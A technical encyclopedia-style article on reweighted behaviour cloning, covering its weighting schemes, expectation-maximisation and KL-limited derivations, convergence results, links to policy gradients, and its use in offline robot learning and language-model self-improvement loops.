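# Reweighted behaviour cloning in offline reinforcement learning and in the self-improvement of language models

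## What reweighted behaviour cloning is

Reweighted behaviour cloning is a machine-learning method that trains a system to imitate recorded behaviour, giving more weight to behaviour that earned a higher reward. Plain behaviour cloning imitates good and bad behaviour equally. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward, usually by trial and error, in which the agent acts, receives a score and adjusts. Reweighted cloning also uses a reward score, but trains the system by imitation.

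Roboticists used the method in the 2000s to train controllers for simulated arms. Since 2022, developers have used it to improve language models in a loop. The model writes answers, an outside check scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the better ones and start again. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) call cloning on filtered data the predominant way to fine-tune language models.

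### The objective and its weights

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in a given situation. Here it is always a probability distribution, written π(y | x), the probability of action y in situation x. For a language model, x is a prompt and y is an answer. Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy until the recorded actions become as probable as possible, which in practice means maximising the average of log π(y | x) over the dataset. The reweighted version adds one factor:

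J(π) = average over the dataset of w(x, y) · log π(y | x)

The weight w(x, y) is never negative, and it rises with the reward. A weight of 2 is equivalent to including an example in the dataset twice, and a weight of 0 to removing it. Methods differ mostly in the weight function w and the source of the data.

A small case shows what the choice does. Suppose a dataset holds one sentence to translate and four different translations of it, A to D, each recorded once, with scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0. If the policy can take any shape, the objective has an exact solution: each translation gets a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The table gives those shares. It also gives the average score of the resulting policy and its KL divergence from the data, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. (It is the average, under the new distribution, of the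 log of the ratio between new and old probabilities, and it is zero when the two agree.)

| Weight w | A (1.0) | B (0.6) | C (0.4) | D (0.0) | Average score | KL from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (plain cloning) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 if the score exceeds 0.5, else 0 (filter) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| The score itself | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
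| exp(advantage/β), β = 0.5 | 53% | 24% | 16% | 7% | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| exp(advantage/β), β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 0.99 | 1.28 |

The advantage in the last two rows is a translation's score minus the average score for that sentence, 0.5. The constant β is the temperature: the smaller it is, the more the best examples dominate. (Language models have another temperature, which sets how random their outputs are, and the two have nothing to do with each other.)

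The filter is crude because it treats A and B as equals and discards C, although C scored almost as well as B. Weighting by the score keeps those distinctions but depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change which translation is better, but it flattens the shares to 33, 27, 23 and 17 per cent. Exponential weights avoid this problem because a constant added to every score cancels out. However, a few examples can get enormous weights and destabilise training. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) therefore caps the weights.

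No choice of w rewards a fifth translation that nobody recorded. A neural network will generalise to some extent, and so raise the probability of answers resembling A, but the objective has no term for them. It also has no term that pushes the policy away from D, which loses probability only because the others gain it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of these methods to the lack of such a term. Once the bad examples are removed, the objective has an upper bound, so training cannot increase it without limit by making some answer ever less likely.

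### Returns, advantages and critics

Robots and game-playing programs usually take a sequence of actions. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The return of an action is the total reward that follows it, usually with later rewards discounted. A critic is a learned function that predicts the expected return of a state or an action. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the policy's average return in the same state.

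Subtracting the average return doesn't change the relative exponential weights within a single state, because constants cancel, but it matters a great deal across states. Suppose the dataset also held an easy sentence whose translations all scored between 0.9 and 1.0, averaging 0.95. With weights of exp(return/β) and β = 0.1, the worst translation of the easy sentence would count about twenty times as much as B, the second-best translation of the hard one, so training would focus mostly on sentences the model already handles well. With advantages in the exponent, B counts more than four times as much as the easy sentence's worst translation. Filters have a similar problem, and one remedy is to set a separate threshold for each prompt.

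Another reason to use a critic is that an action can earn a high reward by luck. Suppose an agent can choose between a steady action that earns 0.6 and a gamble that earns 1.0 three times in ten and otherwise nothing. A filter that keeps only actions with a reward of at least 0.8 keeps only the successful gambles, and a policy cloned from them gambles every time, for an average of 0.3. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023) write that telling good behaviour from lucky behaviour is far from trivial in a random environment, and that learned value functions can help. A critic trained on enough gambles would value each one at 0.3, whether or not it succeeded.

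Peng and colleagues derive the exponential weights by looking for the policy that improves most on the one that produced the data, while keeping its KL divergence from that policy within a fixed limit. The solution multiplies each action's old probability by exp(advantage/β), where β is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. A tighter limit gives a larger β and keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Fitting a neural network to this solution gives the weighted objective above. The limit is needed because the advantages are estimated for the old policy and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it.

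### A language model as a policy

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, describe how text generation fits this scheme. The starting state is the prompt. Each action is a token, a word or piece of a word, and the next state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The reward is zero until the model ends its answer, when the whole answer receives a single score. We can equally treat the complete answer as a single action chosen from a very large set of possible answers, as in the x and y notation.

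The two descriptions agree because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the answer's weight multiplies each token's log-probability equally. If a solution to a mathematics problem starts with a mistake, recovers and ends with the right number, a filter that checks only the final number keeps the whole solution, and the model learns the mistake along with the recovery.

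Language is easier than robotics in one respect, because appending a token to a text involves no chance and all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. If the scoring is also deterministic, the same answer always earns the same score, unlike the gamble in the earlier example. Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge that threshold filters can favour high-variance outcomes in random environments, but they rely on this determinism to set this concern aside. Their argument is sound for a model that answers a question in one go. It is weaker for agents that browse the web or operate software, because a page may load on one attempt and fail on the next.

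The score comes from either a verifier or a reward model. A verifier checks an answer against a known result, such as the solution to a sum, or against a test, such as the unit tests for a program. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and it returns a graded score that is only as reliable as its predictions.

### Where the method came from

The mathematics of reweighted behaviour cloning goes back to *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997). Policy-gradient methods change a policy in steps along an estimate of the gradient of expected reward. The step size matters because small steps are slow and large ones can make the policy worse. Dayan and Hinton studied a procedure of Hinton's from 1989 that does not follow a gradient, and showed that under certain conditions it is guaranteed to raise the average return even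 when it changes the parameters a lot. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique from 1977 that alternates between two operations. In the reinforcement-learning version, the first operation reweights the samples according to reward and the second refits the policy to the reweighted samples by maximum likelihood.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands move its hand along a desired path, without an accurate model of its own mechanics. Gradient methods were too slow for learning during operation, and random search could propose commands that were unsafe to run on a real arm. Expectation-maximisation offered smooth improvement, but it required positive rewards, and theirs were unbounded penalties. They therefore passed the rewards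 through an exponential whose constant the algorithm adjusted as it learned. In a one-dimensional example, this adjustment made convergence four times faster.

The method was on-policy, meaning that the policy being trained generated the data, and random noise in its commands provided exploration. After about two hours of practice, a simulated arm with three joints produced commands almost identical to the analytically optimal ones. A seven-joint arm trained for about six hours tracked its path nearly as well, though its joint commands were further from optimal. Peters and Schaal treated each command as if it produced its reward immediately, as each answer does when a language model receives one score per answer.

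On-policy learning discards its data after each update, and collecting more may be expensive or dangerous for a hospital or a self-driving car. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of data recorded beforehand by some other policy. Prudencio and colleagues date the field's rapid growth from late 2018. Its central difficulty is distribution shift, the mismatch between the situations and actions in the training data and those the trained policy meets or produces. A critic may badly overrate an action that is absent from the data, and without new experience the error goes uncorrected. Weighted cloning avoids much of this danger because it only raises the probability of actions in the data. Peng and colleagues used weighted cloning to learn from data collected by many earlier policies, and critic-regularized regression, published in 2020, obtained its weights from a learned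 critic.

Good text for language models to imitate was scarce. Human experts write worked solutions slowly and at some cost, whereas a model can produce thousands and a verifier can mark them. STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) had a model write reasoning for each problem, kept the attempts that reached the right answer and fine-tuned on those. Gulcehre and colleagues also wanted to avoid the heavy computation of online methods, which must keep sampling from a changing policy. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified the ReST procedure to right-or-wrong scores and derived it from expectation-maximisation, citing Dayan and Hinton as well as Peters and Schaal.

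### The loop, and how it differs from offline learning

These language-model methods repeat four steps, and one full cycle is a round:

1. Generate: sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score: run the verifier or reward model on every answer.
3. Weight: turn the scores into weights, most often by keeping the good answers and dropping the rest.
4. Fit: fine-tune on the weighted answers, and use the resulting model for the next round.

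The fourth step varies more than the outline suggests. Gulcehre and colleagues continue from the latest model and fit it to the same batch several times, raising the threshold each time, before they sample again. Singh and colleagues restart from the original pretrained model in every round, so improvements carry over only through the data. They found that this better preserved performance on other tasks. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, also restarts from the same base model but fine-tunes it on all the verified attempts accumulated so far. It then adds a stage of online reinforcement learning to get past the plateau that fine-tuning reaches.

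Strictly offline learning uses a dataset that never grows, so it would stop after one round. The loop collects new data in every round, using the policy as changed by the previous round. If the first model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the second once in ten, the same number of attempts gives the second batch ten times as many correct solutions. The older literature calls this growing-batch learning. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, define it as successive rounds in which a fixed policy collects a batch of data and may then change before the next. Fully online methods refresh their data after every small update. In the loop, the data match the policy when fitting begins, but the policy moves further from them as fitting goes on.

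Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count a process as self-improvement if it runs repeatedly without continuing human supervision, and they allow outside verifiers and reward models. "Self" therefore covers generation and training. In most of the methods above, something outside the model judges which outputs are good, and how far the process can be trusted depends heavily on that judgement.

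The evidence on how well reweighted behaviour cloning works varies in kind and quality. Proofs can establish that a round of reweighting raises the expected score, but only under assumptions that no real system meets, such as a perfect fit and unlimited samples. Experiments on simulated robots use a known reward and often a fixed dataset, so they can separate the effect of the weights from that of fresh data. Language-model experiments test the whole loop on tasks people care about, but a higher benchmark score may come from the filter, the number of samples or errors in the reward model, and separating these causes requires careful controls. Comparisons with policy-gradient methods can show how much performance is lost by discarding failed samples, provided both methods receive the same computing budget. Measurements of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct,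 can detect when a model has become more reliable by producing a narrower range of answers. Developers' accounts of their production models establish that companies use the method at scale, but they seldom include a comparison run without it to show how much it contributed.

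## What the mathematics proves about repeated reweighting

Two separate derivations lead to the weighted cloning objective. Dayan and Hinton treat reward as the probability of success and use expectation-maximisation to fit the policy to successful answers. Peng and colleagues look for the best policy within a fixed distance of the old one. Both derivations give the same kind of update, but their guarantees cover different quantities, which explains how a round of training can make a policy worse.

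### Reweighting as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues write out the argument for language models. They attach to each answer y a binary variable O, which equals 1 if the answer succeeds. The probability of success, p(O = 1 | x, y), is proportional to f(r(x, y)), where r is the reward and f is any non-negative function that never decreases. Now suppose we know that an answer to prompt x succeeded but not which answer it was. The best policy is the one that makes this observation most probable, so the quantity to maximise is

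log p(O = 1 | x) = log Σ π(y | x) · p(O = 1 | x, y)

with the sum running over every possible answer. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. The standard remedy introduces a second distribution over answers, q, and applies Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The result is a lower bound:

log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ (average under q of log p(O = 1 | x, y)) − KL(q ‖ π)

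The algorithm raises this bound in two alternating steps.

1. The E-step holds the policy at π_old and chooses the best q, which is proportional to π_old(y | x) · f(r(x, y)). This is the old policy reweighted by reward. With this q the bound equals the left-hand side exactly.
2. The M-step holds q and changes the policy. Only the KL term contains π, and it shrinks as the average of log π(y | x) under q grows. Samples from the old policy, each with weight f(r), can stand in for samples from q, so this step is reweighted behaviour cloning.

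The guarantee holds because the E-step makes the bound equal to the true value for the old policy, and the M-step then raises the bound. The true value for the new policy can't lie below the raised bound, so it is higher than the old policy's. The M-step doesn't have to fit the policy fully, because any increase in the weighted log-likelihood raises the bound.

Two things weaken this guarantee in practice. First, the averages are over everything the old policy could write, but a real batch is a finite sample, and a network can raise the likelihood of a batch by memorising it. Second, Singh and colleagues restart from the pretrained model, so the argument applies to their method only if the newly fitted model gives the reweighted answers at least as much likelihood as the previous round's model did. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) similarly caution in *Reinforcement learning is supervised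 learning on optimized data* that supervised learning is usually more stable than reinforcement learning, but repeated supervised learning may be less stable than training on a fixed dataset.

The algorithm keeps the average of f(r) from falling. If f(r) = r, this is the average reward. With exponential weights, it is the average of exp(r/β), which a policy can raise while lowering the average reward.

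### Reweighting as improvement under a KL limit

Peng and colleagues need no success variable. For a single prompt, they maximise the average advantage A(y), and the multiplier β turns their KL limit, ε, into a price:

Σ π(y) A(y) + β · [ε − Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_old(y))]

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, makes A(y) − β log(π(y)/π_old(y)) the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

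π*(y) = π_old(y) · exp(A(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If one answer's advantage exceeds another's by β, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7.

A neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly, so the next step is a projection, which finds the network whose distribution π_θ has the smallest KL(π* ‖ π_θ). Only the term −Σ π*(y) log π_θ(y) in this divergence depends on the network. Estimating that term with samples from the old policy gives each sample the weight exp(A(y)/β), so minimising the estimate is again weighted cloning.

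The derivation involves two approximations. Strictly, each weight should be divided by Z, which differs between states, but Peng and colleagues leave it out. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) point out that Z is hard to evaluate from recorded data alone, and subtract the average value as a rough substitute. The second approximation matters more for robots than for language models. A new policy leads a robot into new states, but Peng and colleagues average over the states that the old policy visited, which is accurate only while the two policies stay close. A model that answers separate prompts does not have this problem because its answers do not affect which prompts come next.

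The two derivations agree for exponential weights. If f(r) = exp(r/β), then log f(r) = r/β, so the E-step maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, as in the constrained problem. If f(r) = r, the E-step instead maximises the average *logarithm* of the reward minus the KL divergence.

### What exact rounds do

Now suppose that the policy can take any shape and that the algorithm knows all the averages exactly. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that a round with weights equal to the return has a closed form:

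π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return of action a in state s, and V(s) is the old policy's average return in that state. For a language model with one fixed score per answer, Q is the answer's score and V is the model's average score on the prompt. The formula holds because the average of log π under a distribution q is largest when π equals q. The same reasoning applies to any weight, and *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states the general rule that weighted fine-tuning fits a policy proportional to the sampling policy times the weight. Two methods with the same loss function and optimiser can therefore train towards different policies if their weights or sampling policies differ.

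In this example, a prompt has three possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Each round of reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by its reward and divides by the average reward, which is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.45 in the first round. The table shows the result of repeating this.

| Exact rounds | Worst answer (0.2) | Middle answer (0.5) | Best answer (1.0) | Average reward |
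|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.254 | 0.678 | 0.819 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.155 | 0.828 | 0.909 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.954 | 0.977 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The middle answer gains probability in the first round and loses it afterwards, because an answer gains probability only while its reward is above the current average, and that average rises from 0.45 to 0.656.

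The proof that an exact round never lowers the average takes one line of algebra. The new average is the old policy's average of Q² divided by V. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

new average = V + (variance of Q) / V

In the example, the variance is 0.0925. Dividing it by the average, 0.45, gives 0.206, which is the gain from 0.450 to 0.656. A variance can't be negative, so the average can't fall. For tasks with many steps, this calculation covers only an agent that picks one action by the new rule and then goes back to the old one. Štrupl and colleagues complete the proof with the standard argument that if using the new rule for one action doesn't lower the expected return from any state, using it for every action doesn't either.

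The formula also implies that a model whose answers all earn the same score gains nothing from reweighting, however low that score is. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) concludes that nearly deterministic policies stall learning even when they perform well. It also extends the result to any positive weight f(r) that increases with the reward r. The gain is then the covariance of r and f(r) divided by the average of f(r), and this is never negative. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) proves a similar lemma that covers filters and thresholded advantages. It adds that reweighting never gives probability to an action that the old policy would not take. If no action passes the filter, every weight is zero and the formula is undefined, so the method keeps the old policy.

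After k exact rounds, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times its reward to the power k. In the example, each round multiplies the best answer's odds against the worst by five and its odds against the middle one by two. Adding 1 to every reward would shrink these ratios, and the average reward after the first round would be only 0.514 on the original scale. In tasks with many steps, Q improves along with the policy, so the original probability is multiplied by the Q of each successive round instead.

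Never getting worse is a weaker property than reaching the best policy, since a sequence of improvements can level off early. Štrupl and colleagues prove that exact reward-weighted regression does reach the optimum, under these conditions:

- every reward is positive, and its size is bounded;
- the starting policy gives some probability to every action;
- the algorithm knows Q and V exactly;
- the policy can take any shape, with no neural network to approximate it;
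- the weights use the reward itself, or a linear rescaling of it.

They also require some regularity, such as rewards that vary continuously with the action. With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall from the optimum shrinks at least geometrically. In the table it roughly halves each round, because the second-best answer has half the reward of the best. With continuous actions, convergence can be slower. Štrupl and colleagues illustrated the theorem in a small grid of four connected rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for any other move, which kept every reward positive. Averaged over 100 runs from random starting policies, the agent's values converged smoothly to the optimal ones. The program calculated the values from the known rules of the grid, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test how well the method works with sampled data.

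Most of these conditions fail for a language model with a right-or-wrong verifier, including the requirement that rewards be positive. In a task with many steps, a reward of zero can permanently erase an action. Suppose an opening move leads to an excellent solution, but the current policy always fails to finish it. The move's Q-value is then zero, so an exact update removes the move before the policy can learn to finish.

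With one score per answer, right-or-wrong rewards make the exact theory almost trivial. Raising 0 or 1 to any power changes nothing, so a single exact round deletes all the wrong answers and later rounds have nothing left to do. *TailSFT* (2026) describes the target in these terms: discard every unrewarded response and rescale the initial policy. The correct answers keep their old proportions, so a solution that was four times as common as another stays four times as common. (A finite sample distorts these proportions, which is one way in which repeated rounds cost a model variety.)

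Later rounds can therefore help only through sampling and generalisation. A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts has a 28 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. For most such problems, the first batch contains no correct answer, so the filter leaves nothing to train on. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 5 per cent, the next batch of 32 has an 81 per cent chance of including a correct answer. The theorems above do not account for this transfer between problems, so its size must be measured experimentally.

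### The link with policy gradients

Filtered cloning looks different from policy-gradient training, but the two start in the same direction. The policy gradient is the gradient of the average reward, Σ π(y) r(y). The derivative of π(y) equals π(y) times the derivative of log π(y), so

gradient of average reward = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y)

With rewards of 0 and 1, only the correct answers remain in the sum. Let p be the success rate. Among correct answers alone, each has probability π(y)/p, and therefore

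gradient of average reward = p · (average of ∇ log π(y) over correct answers)

The factor in brackets is the gradient of filtered cloning. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives this identity for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method.

On a single prompt the factor p changes only the step length, but across several prompts it also sets their relative weight. Suppose a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent. The policy gradient weights them 90 to 1. Cloning on all the correct answers pooled does the same, because the easy problem supplies ninety times as many of them. If developers instead keep an equal number of correct answers for each problem, the factor disappears and training follows the gradient of log p. Raising the success rate on the hard problem from 1 to 2 per cent then counts as much as raising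 it from 45 to 90 per cent on another.

Policy-gradient methods often subtract a baseline, such as the average score, so that failed answers get negative weight and training makes them less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient when the samples come from the current policy, because the expected value of ∇ log π under that policy is zero. It mainly reduces the noise in gradient estimates made from a limited number of samples.

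The identity holds only for the first step, because after that the policy has changed but cloning still uses the old samples. Kim and Barke show that when samples come from another policy q and this is not corrected for, training follows the gradient of an altered reward, r(y) · q(y)/π(y). They study models that receive hints to help them find rare solutions. In one example, the model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 without hints, and 0.10 and 0.02 with them. The answers' effective rewards are therefore 10 and 0.5, although the verifier gives both a 1.

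In filtered cloning, q is the old policy. A correct answer's effective reward falls as training makes the answer more likely, reaching one half when its probability has doubled since sampling. When the policy reaches the reweighted target, every remaining answer has the same effective reward and the gradient vanishes. An on-policy method would collect new samples and continue. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also finds that, without negative examples, the objective keeps the policy close to the sampler, which limits how far the policy can improve before it needs new samples.

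### A lower bound on the average reward

Qin and Springenberg reach this limit by a different argument. They show that fine-tuning on curated data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, and their bound is a special case of one that Nicolas Le Roux published in 2016. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trace the bound to the elementary inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for any positive number u, with equality only at u = 1.

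Let u(y) = π(y)/π_old(y), the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. As long as the old policy could have produced every answer that the new one gives, the new policy's average reward equals the average of u(y) · r(y) over the old policy's samples. Replacing u with 1 + log u gives

average reward ≥ average over old samples of r(y) · [1 + log π(y) − log π_old(y)]

Only r(y) · log π(y) depends on the new policy, so maximising the right-hand side is reward-weighted cloning. The bound holds however far the new policy moves from the old one, unlike a local approximation. If the bound for a new policy exceeds the old policy's average reward, the new policy has a higher average reward, even if the fit is imperfect.

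The bound becomes loose as u moves away from 1. When an answer becomes ten times as likely, its contribution to the average reward also grows tenfold, but the bound counts only 1 + log 10 ≈ 3.3 times the original contribution. The three-answer example shows the consequences.

| Policy (worst, middle, best answer) | True average reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (old policy) | 0.450 | 0.450 |
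| 0.222, 0.333, 0.444 (one exact round) | 0.656 | 0.544 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.252 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.000 | minus infinity |

The bound is highest at the one-round policy. Beyond that point it falls while the true reward keeps rising, and at the best possible policy it is negative infinity. This happens because the worst answer earned a reward of 0.2, so its log-probability has a positive weight in the objective, and that log-probability goes to negative infinity as the answer's probability goes to zero. The mathematical case for repeated rounds is that sampling again from the new policy creates a new bound that equals the true reward at that policy.

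A tighter bound can replace some of that sampling. Qin and Springenberg multiply each example's weight by q(y)/π_old(y), for a distribution q that they choose. The bound then equals the true reward when the policy is q, instead of when it is the old policy. If q follows the policy as it trains, the bound stays closer to the true reward, but the ratios can become extreme. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Qin and Springenberg's settings clip them to between 0.2 and 1.8. Zhu and colleagues find a related problem in Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each demonstration by the probability the model currently gives it. They prove that its bound is tighter than that of ordinary fine-tuning whenever those probabilities vary. But demonstrations that are already likely gain weight and become more likely, so the model concentrates on fewer and fewer of them. To counter this, they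 add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The comparisons with policy-gradient methods cover whether tighter bounds improve results.

Ghosh and colleagues combine these results in one description. They split each round into an improvement operator, which turns the policy into a better target, and a projection operator, which finds the closest policy that the network can represent. REINFORCE takes one gradient step of the projection and then recomputes the target, while reward-weighted regression completes the projection. With weights proportional to the return, the best policy the network can represent is a fixed point, so another round leaves it unchanged. This may fail when returns are raised to a higher power, because a better target can have a worse projection. In a four-room grid where all states shared the same policy parameters, they found that higher powers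 generally sped up early learning but could lead to a suboptimal policy. Gradually lowering the power to 1 kept the speed and reached the optimum. For exponential weights, they knew of no projection that is guaranteed to keep the best policy fixed.

### Lucky outcomes and transformed rewards

So far every answer has had a fixed reward. When rewards are random, exponential weights can favour the worse action, as Wang and colleagues show with a two-armed slot machine. Arm one pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. Arm two always pays 0.9. Arm one accounts for two thirds of the recorded actions.

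Suppose that each recorded pull gets the weight exp(payoff/β), where β is the temperature. Subtracting the average payoff first would make no difference, because there is only one state. The winning pulls of arm one and the pulls of arm two each make up a third of the data. A winning pull of arm one has a larger weight than a pull of arm two, exp(1/β) against exp(0.9/β), and the losing pulls of arm one add some more. Arm one therefore gets more than half of the total weight at every temperature. Its share is lowest at β = 0.46, where it is 58 per cent.

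This result depends partly on the two-to-one imbalance in the recorded data, which fresh samples can correct. Each exact round multiplies the odds of arm one by the ratio of arm one's average weight to arm two's. At β = 1 the ratio is 0.76, and arm two gradually wins. At β = 0.1 it is 1.36, and the policy moves towards arm one, the worse arm, for as long as training continues. The ratio equals 1 at a β of about 0.14. Weights proportional to the payoff multiply the odds by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Arm one is still slightly ahead after one round, but arm two leads from the second round on. The table compares the weights, using the recorded data for the first round and fresh data for the next nine.

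| Weight | Share of arm two after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| exp(payoff/β), β = 0.1 | 27% | 2% |
| exp(payoff/β), β = 1 | 40% | 89% |
| The payoff itself | 47% | 99% |
| exp(critic's value/β), β = 0.1 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses a perfect critic, which values arm one at 0.5. Wang and colleagues adopt this solution, which succeeds using only the recorded data. With a reliable critic, low temperatures help the most, even though they are the most harmful with raw payoffs.

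A filter that keeps only payoffs above 0.95 retains only wins from arm one, as with the gamble described earlier. Lowering the threshold to the average payoff of 0.63 retains equal numbers of pulls from each arm, so the cloned policy chooses each arm with equal probability.

This is consistent with the theorem that any increasing weight raises the average reward. The theorem concerns the reweighted outcomes, which contain more wins than the original data. But a policy controls only the choice of arm, not the outcome, so projecting the reweighted outcomes onto a policy loses the gain and can reduce the average reward. Ghosh and colleagues warn that this projection may cancel any improvement.

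This happens because an average of transformed rewards can rank actions differently from an average of the rewards themselves. Peters and Schaal claimed in 2007 that a broad class of positive, strictly increasing transformations would leave the optimal solution unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues disprove this with an example of two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 a third of the time and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.67. If each reward r is replaced with 3 to the power r, the first action is worth 3 and the second is worth (1 + 1 + 9)/3 = 3.67. Their convergence theorem therefore allows only linear rescaling. An exponential transformation favours actions with variable rewards, and a lower temperature makes the curve steeper.

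For language models, how much this matters depends on the kind of score. If a complete answer always gets the same score, no increasing transformation can change which answer to a prompt is best. The best answer also stays the same if scores are noisy but can only be right or wrong, as when a software test sometimes fails at random. Any increasing transformation of two possible scores is a linear rescaling, so the answer most likely to pass is still the best.

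Reweighting can be biased when graded scores vary between attempts. Human raters disagree, a language model acting as a judge may give the same essay 6 one time and 9 the next, and an agent's result may depend on whether a website loads. Exponential weights then favour answers with erratic scores. A high threshold does too, because it selects for the chance of exceeding the threshold instead of the average score. Scoring each answer several times and averaging before applying the weight reduces the bias, because the average estimates the expected score, as a critic would.

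A fixed score can act like a random one if the network can't distinguish two kinds of prompt. Suppose that simple and hard questions are equally common, and that brief answers earn 1.0 on simple questions and 0.1 on hard ones, while detailed answers earn 0.7 and 0.8. A model that can distinguish the questions should learn to be brief on the simple ones and detailed on the hard ones. A model that can only use one style for both does better with detailed answers, which average 0.75 against 0.55 for brief ones. Weights proportional to the score lead it to detailed answers. Exponential weights on the raw scores with β = 0.1 instead favour brief answers by a factor of more than five in each round, because they magnify the perfect score that brief answers earn on simple questions.

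## Experiments on simulated robots and fixed datasets

The convergence proofs assume that the algorithm has the exact value of every action. Researchers have mostly used simulated robots to test weighted cloning without that assumption, since they can choose the reward in simulation and a fall damages no hardware. The robots range from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. At each time step, the policy receives the positions and speeds of the joints and outputs a number for each motor. Most tasks reward forward movement.

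Offline experiments use shared datasets recorded from these simulated robots. The standard collection, D4RL, sorts its datasets by the policies that produced them. Random data come from an untrained policy, medium data from a partly trained one, and medium-expert data from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies. Medium-replay data record a policy's behaviour as it trained up to the medium level. A score of 0 matches the performance of a random policy, and 100 matches that of an expert.

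In most of these studies, the researchers choose settings such as the temperature by running the trained policies in the simulator and keeping the best, so the studies are not fully offline. The scores therefore show what a method can reach with good settings, which a hospital with only old records could not find this way.

### Why critics overrate unrecorded actions

In long tasks, a critic usually learns from its own predictions. For each action, it is trained to predict the reward plus the discounted value it assigns to the next state and the action the policy would take there. The reward and next state come from the dataset, but the policy's next action may not, and then nothing in the data corrects the critic's value for that action.

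These errors bias the critic's training targets upward. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each worth 0.5, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.81 on average. A policy that maximises estimated value picks that action, and the inflated estimate enters the target for the preceding state. Researchers call this extrapolation error.

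Wang and colleagues tested D4PG, an ordinary off-policy method that trains its policy to maximise the critic's estimates, with the same data and kind of critic as their own weighted-cloning method. On Humanoid Run, a task with a maximum score of 1,000, D4PG scored 1 and plain cloning scored 382. On Cartpole Swingup, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright, D4PG scored 855 and plain cloning scored 386. The results probably differ between the tasks because recordings can cover most of what a cart and pole can do, but only a tiny part of what a humanoid can do.

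Weighted cloning avoids much of this danger by training the policy only on recorded actions, but it then can't train the policy towards better actions that weren't recorded. If the recorded motor forces in some state are 0.2 and 0.4, and the critic correctly predicts that 0.5 would be better still, weighted cloning moves the policy towards 0.4 but no further.

### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the algorithm that Peng and colleagues built on their KL-limited derivation, normally collects new data as it learns. Each iteration has three steps:

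1. Run the current policy for about 2,000 time steps and add the results to a buffer that holds the most recent 50,000.
2. Fit a value function V(s) to the returns in the buffer by ordinary regression, with 200 gradient steps.
3. Fit the policy to the actions in the buffer with 1,000 gradient steps, weighting each action by exp((return − V(s))/β), up to a fixed cap.

The algorithm estimates returns by blending observed rewards with the previous value function's predictions, because adding up every later reward gives noisy totals. The buffer holds about 25 iterations of data, so V(s) estimates an average over many past policies, and the KL limit keeps the new policy close to the mixture of those policies. Earlier methods adjusted β during training, but Peng and colleagues found that a constant β also worked.

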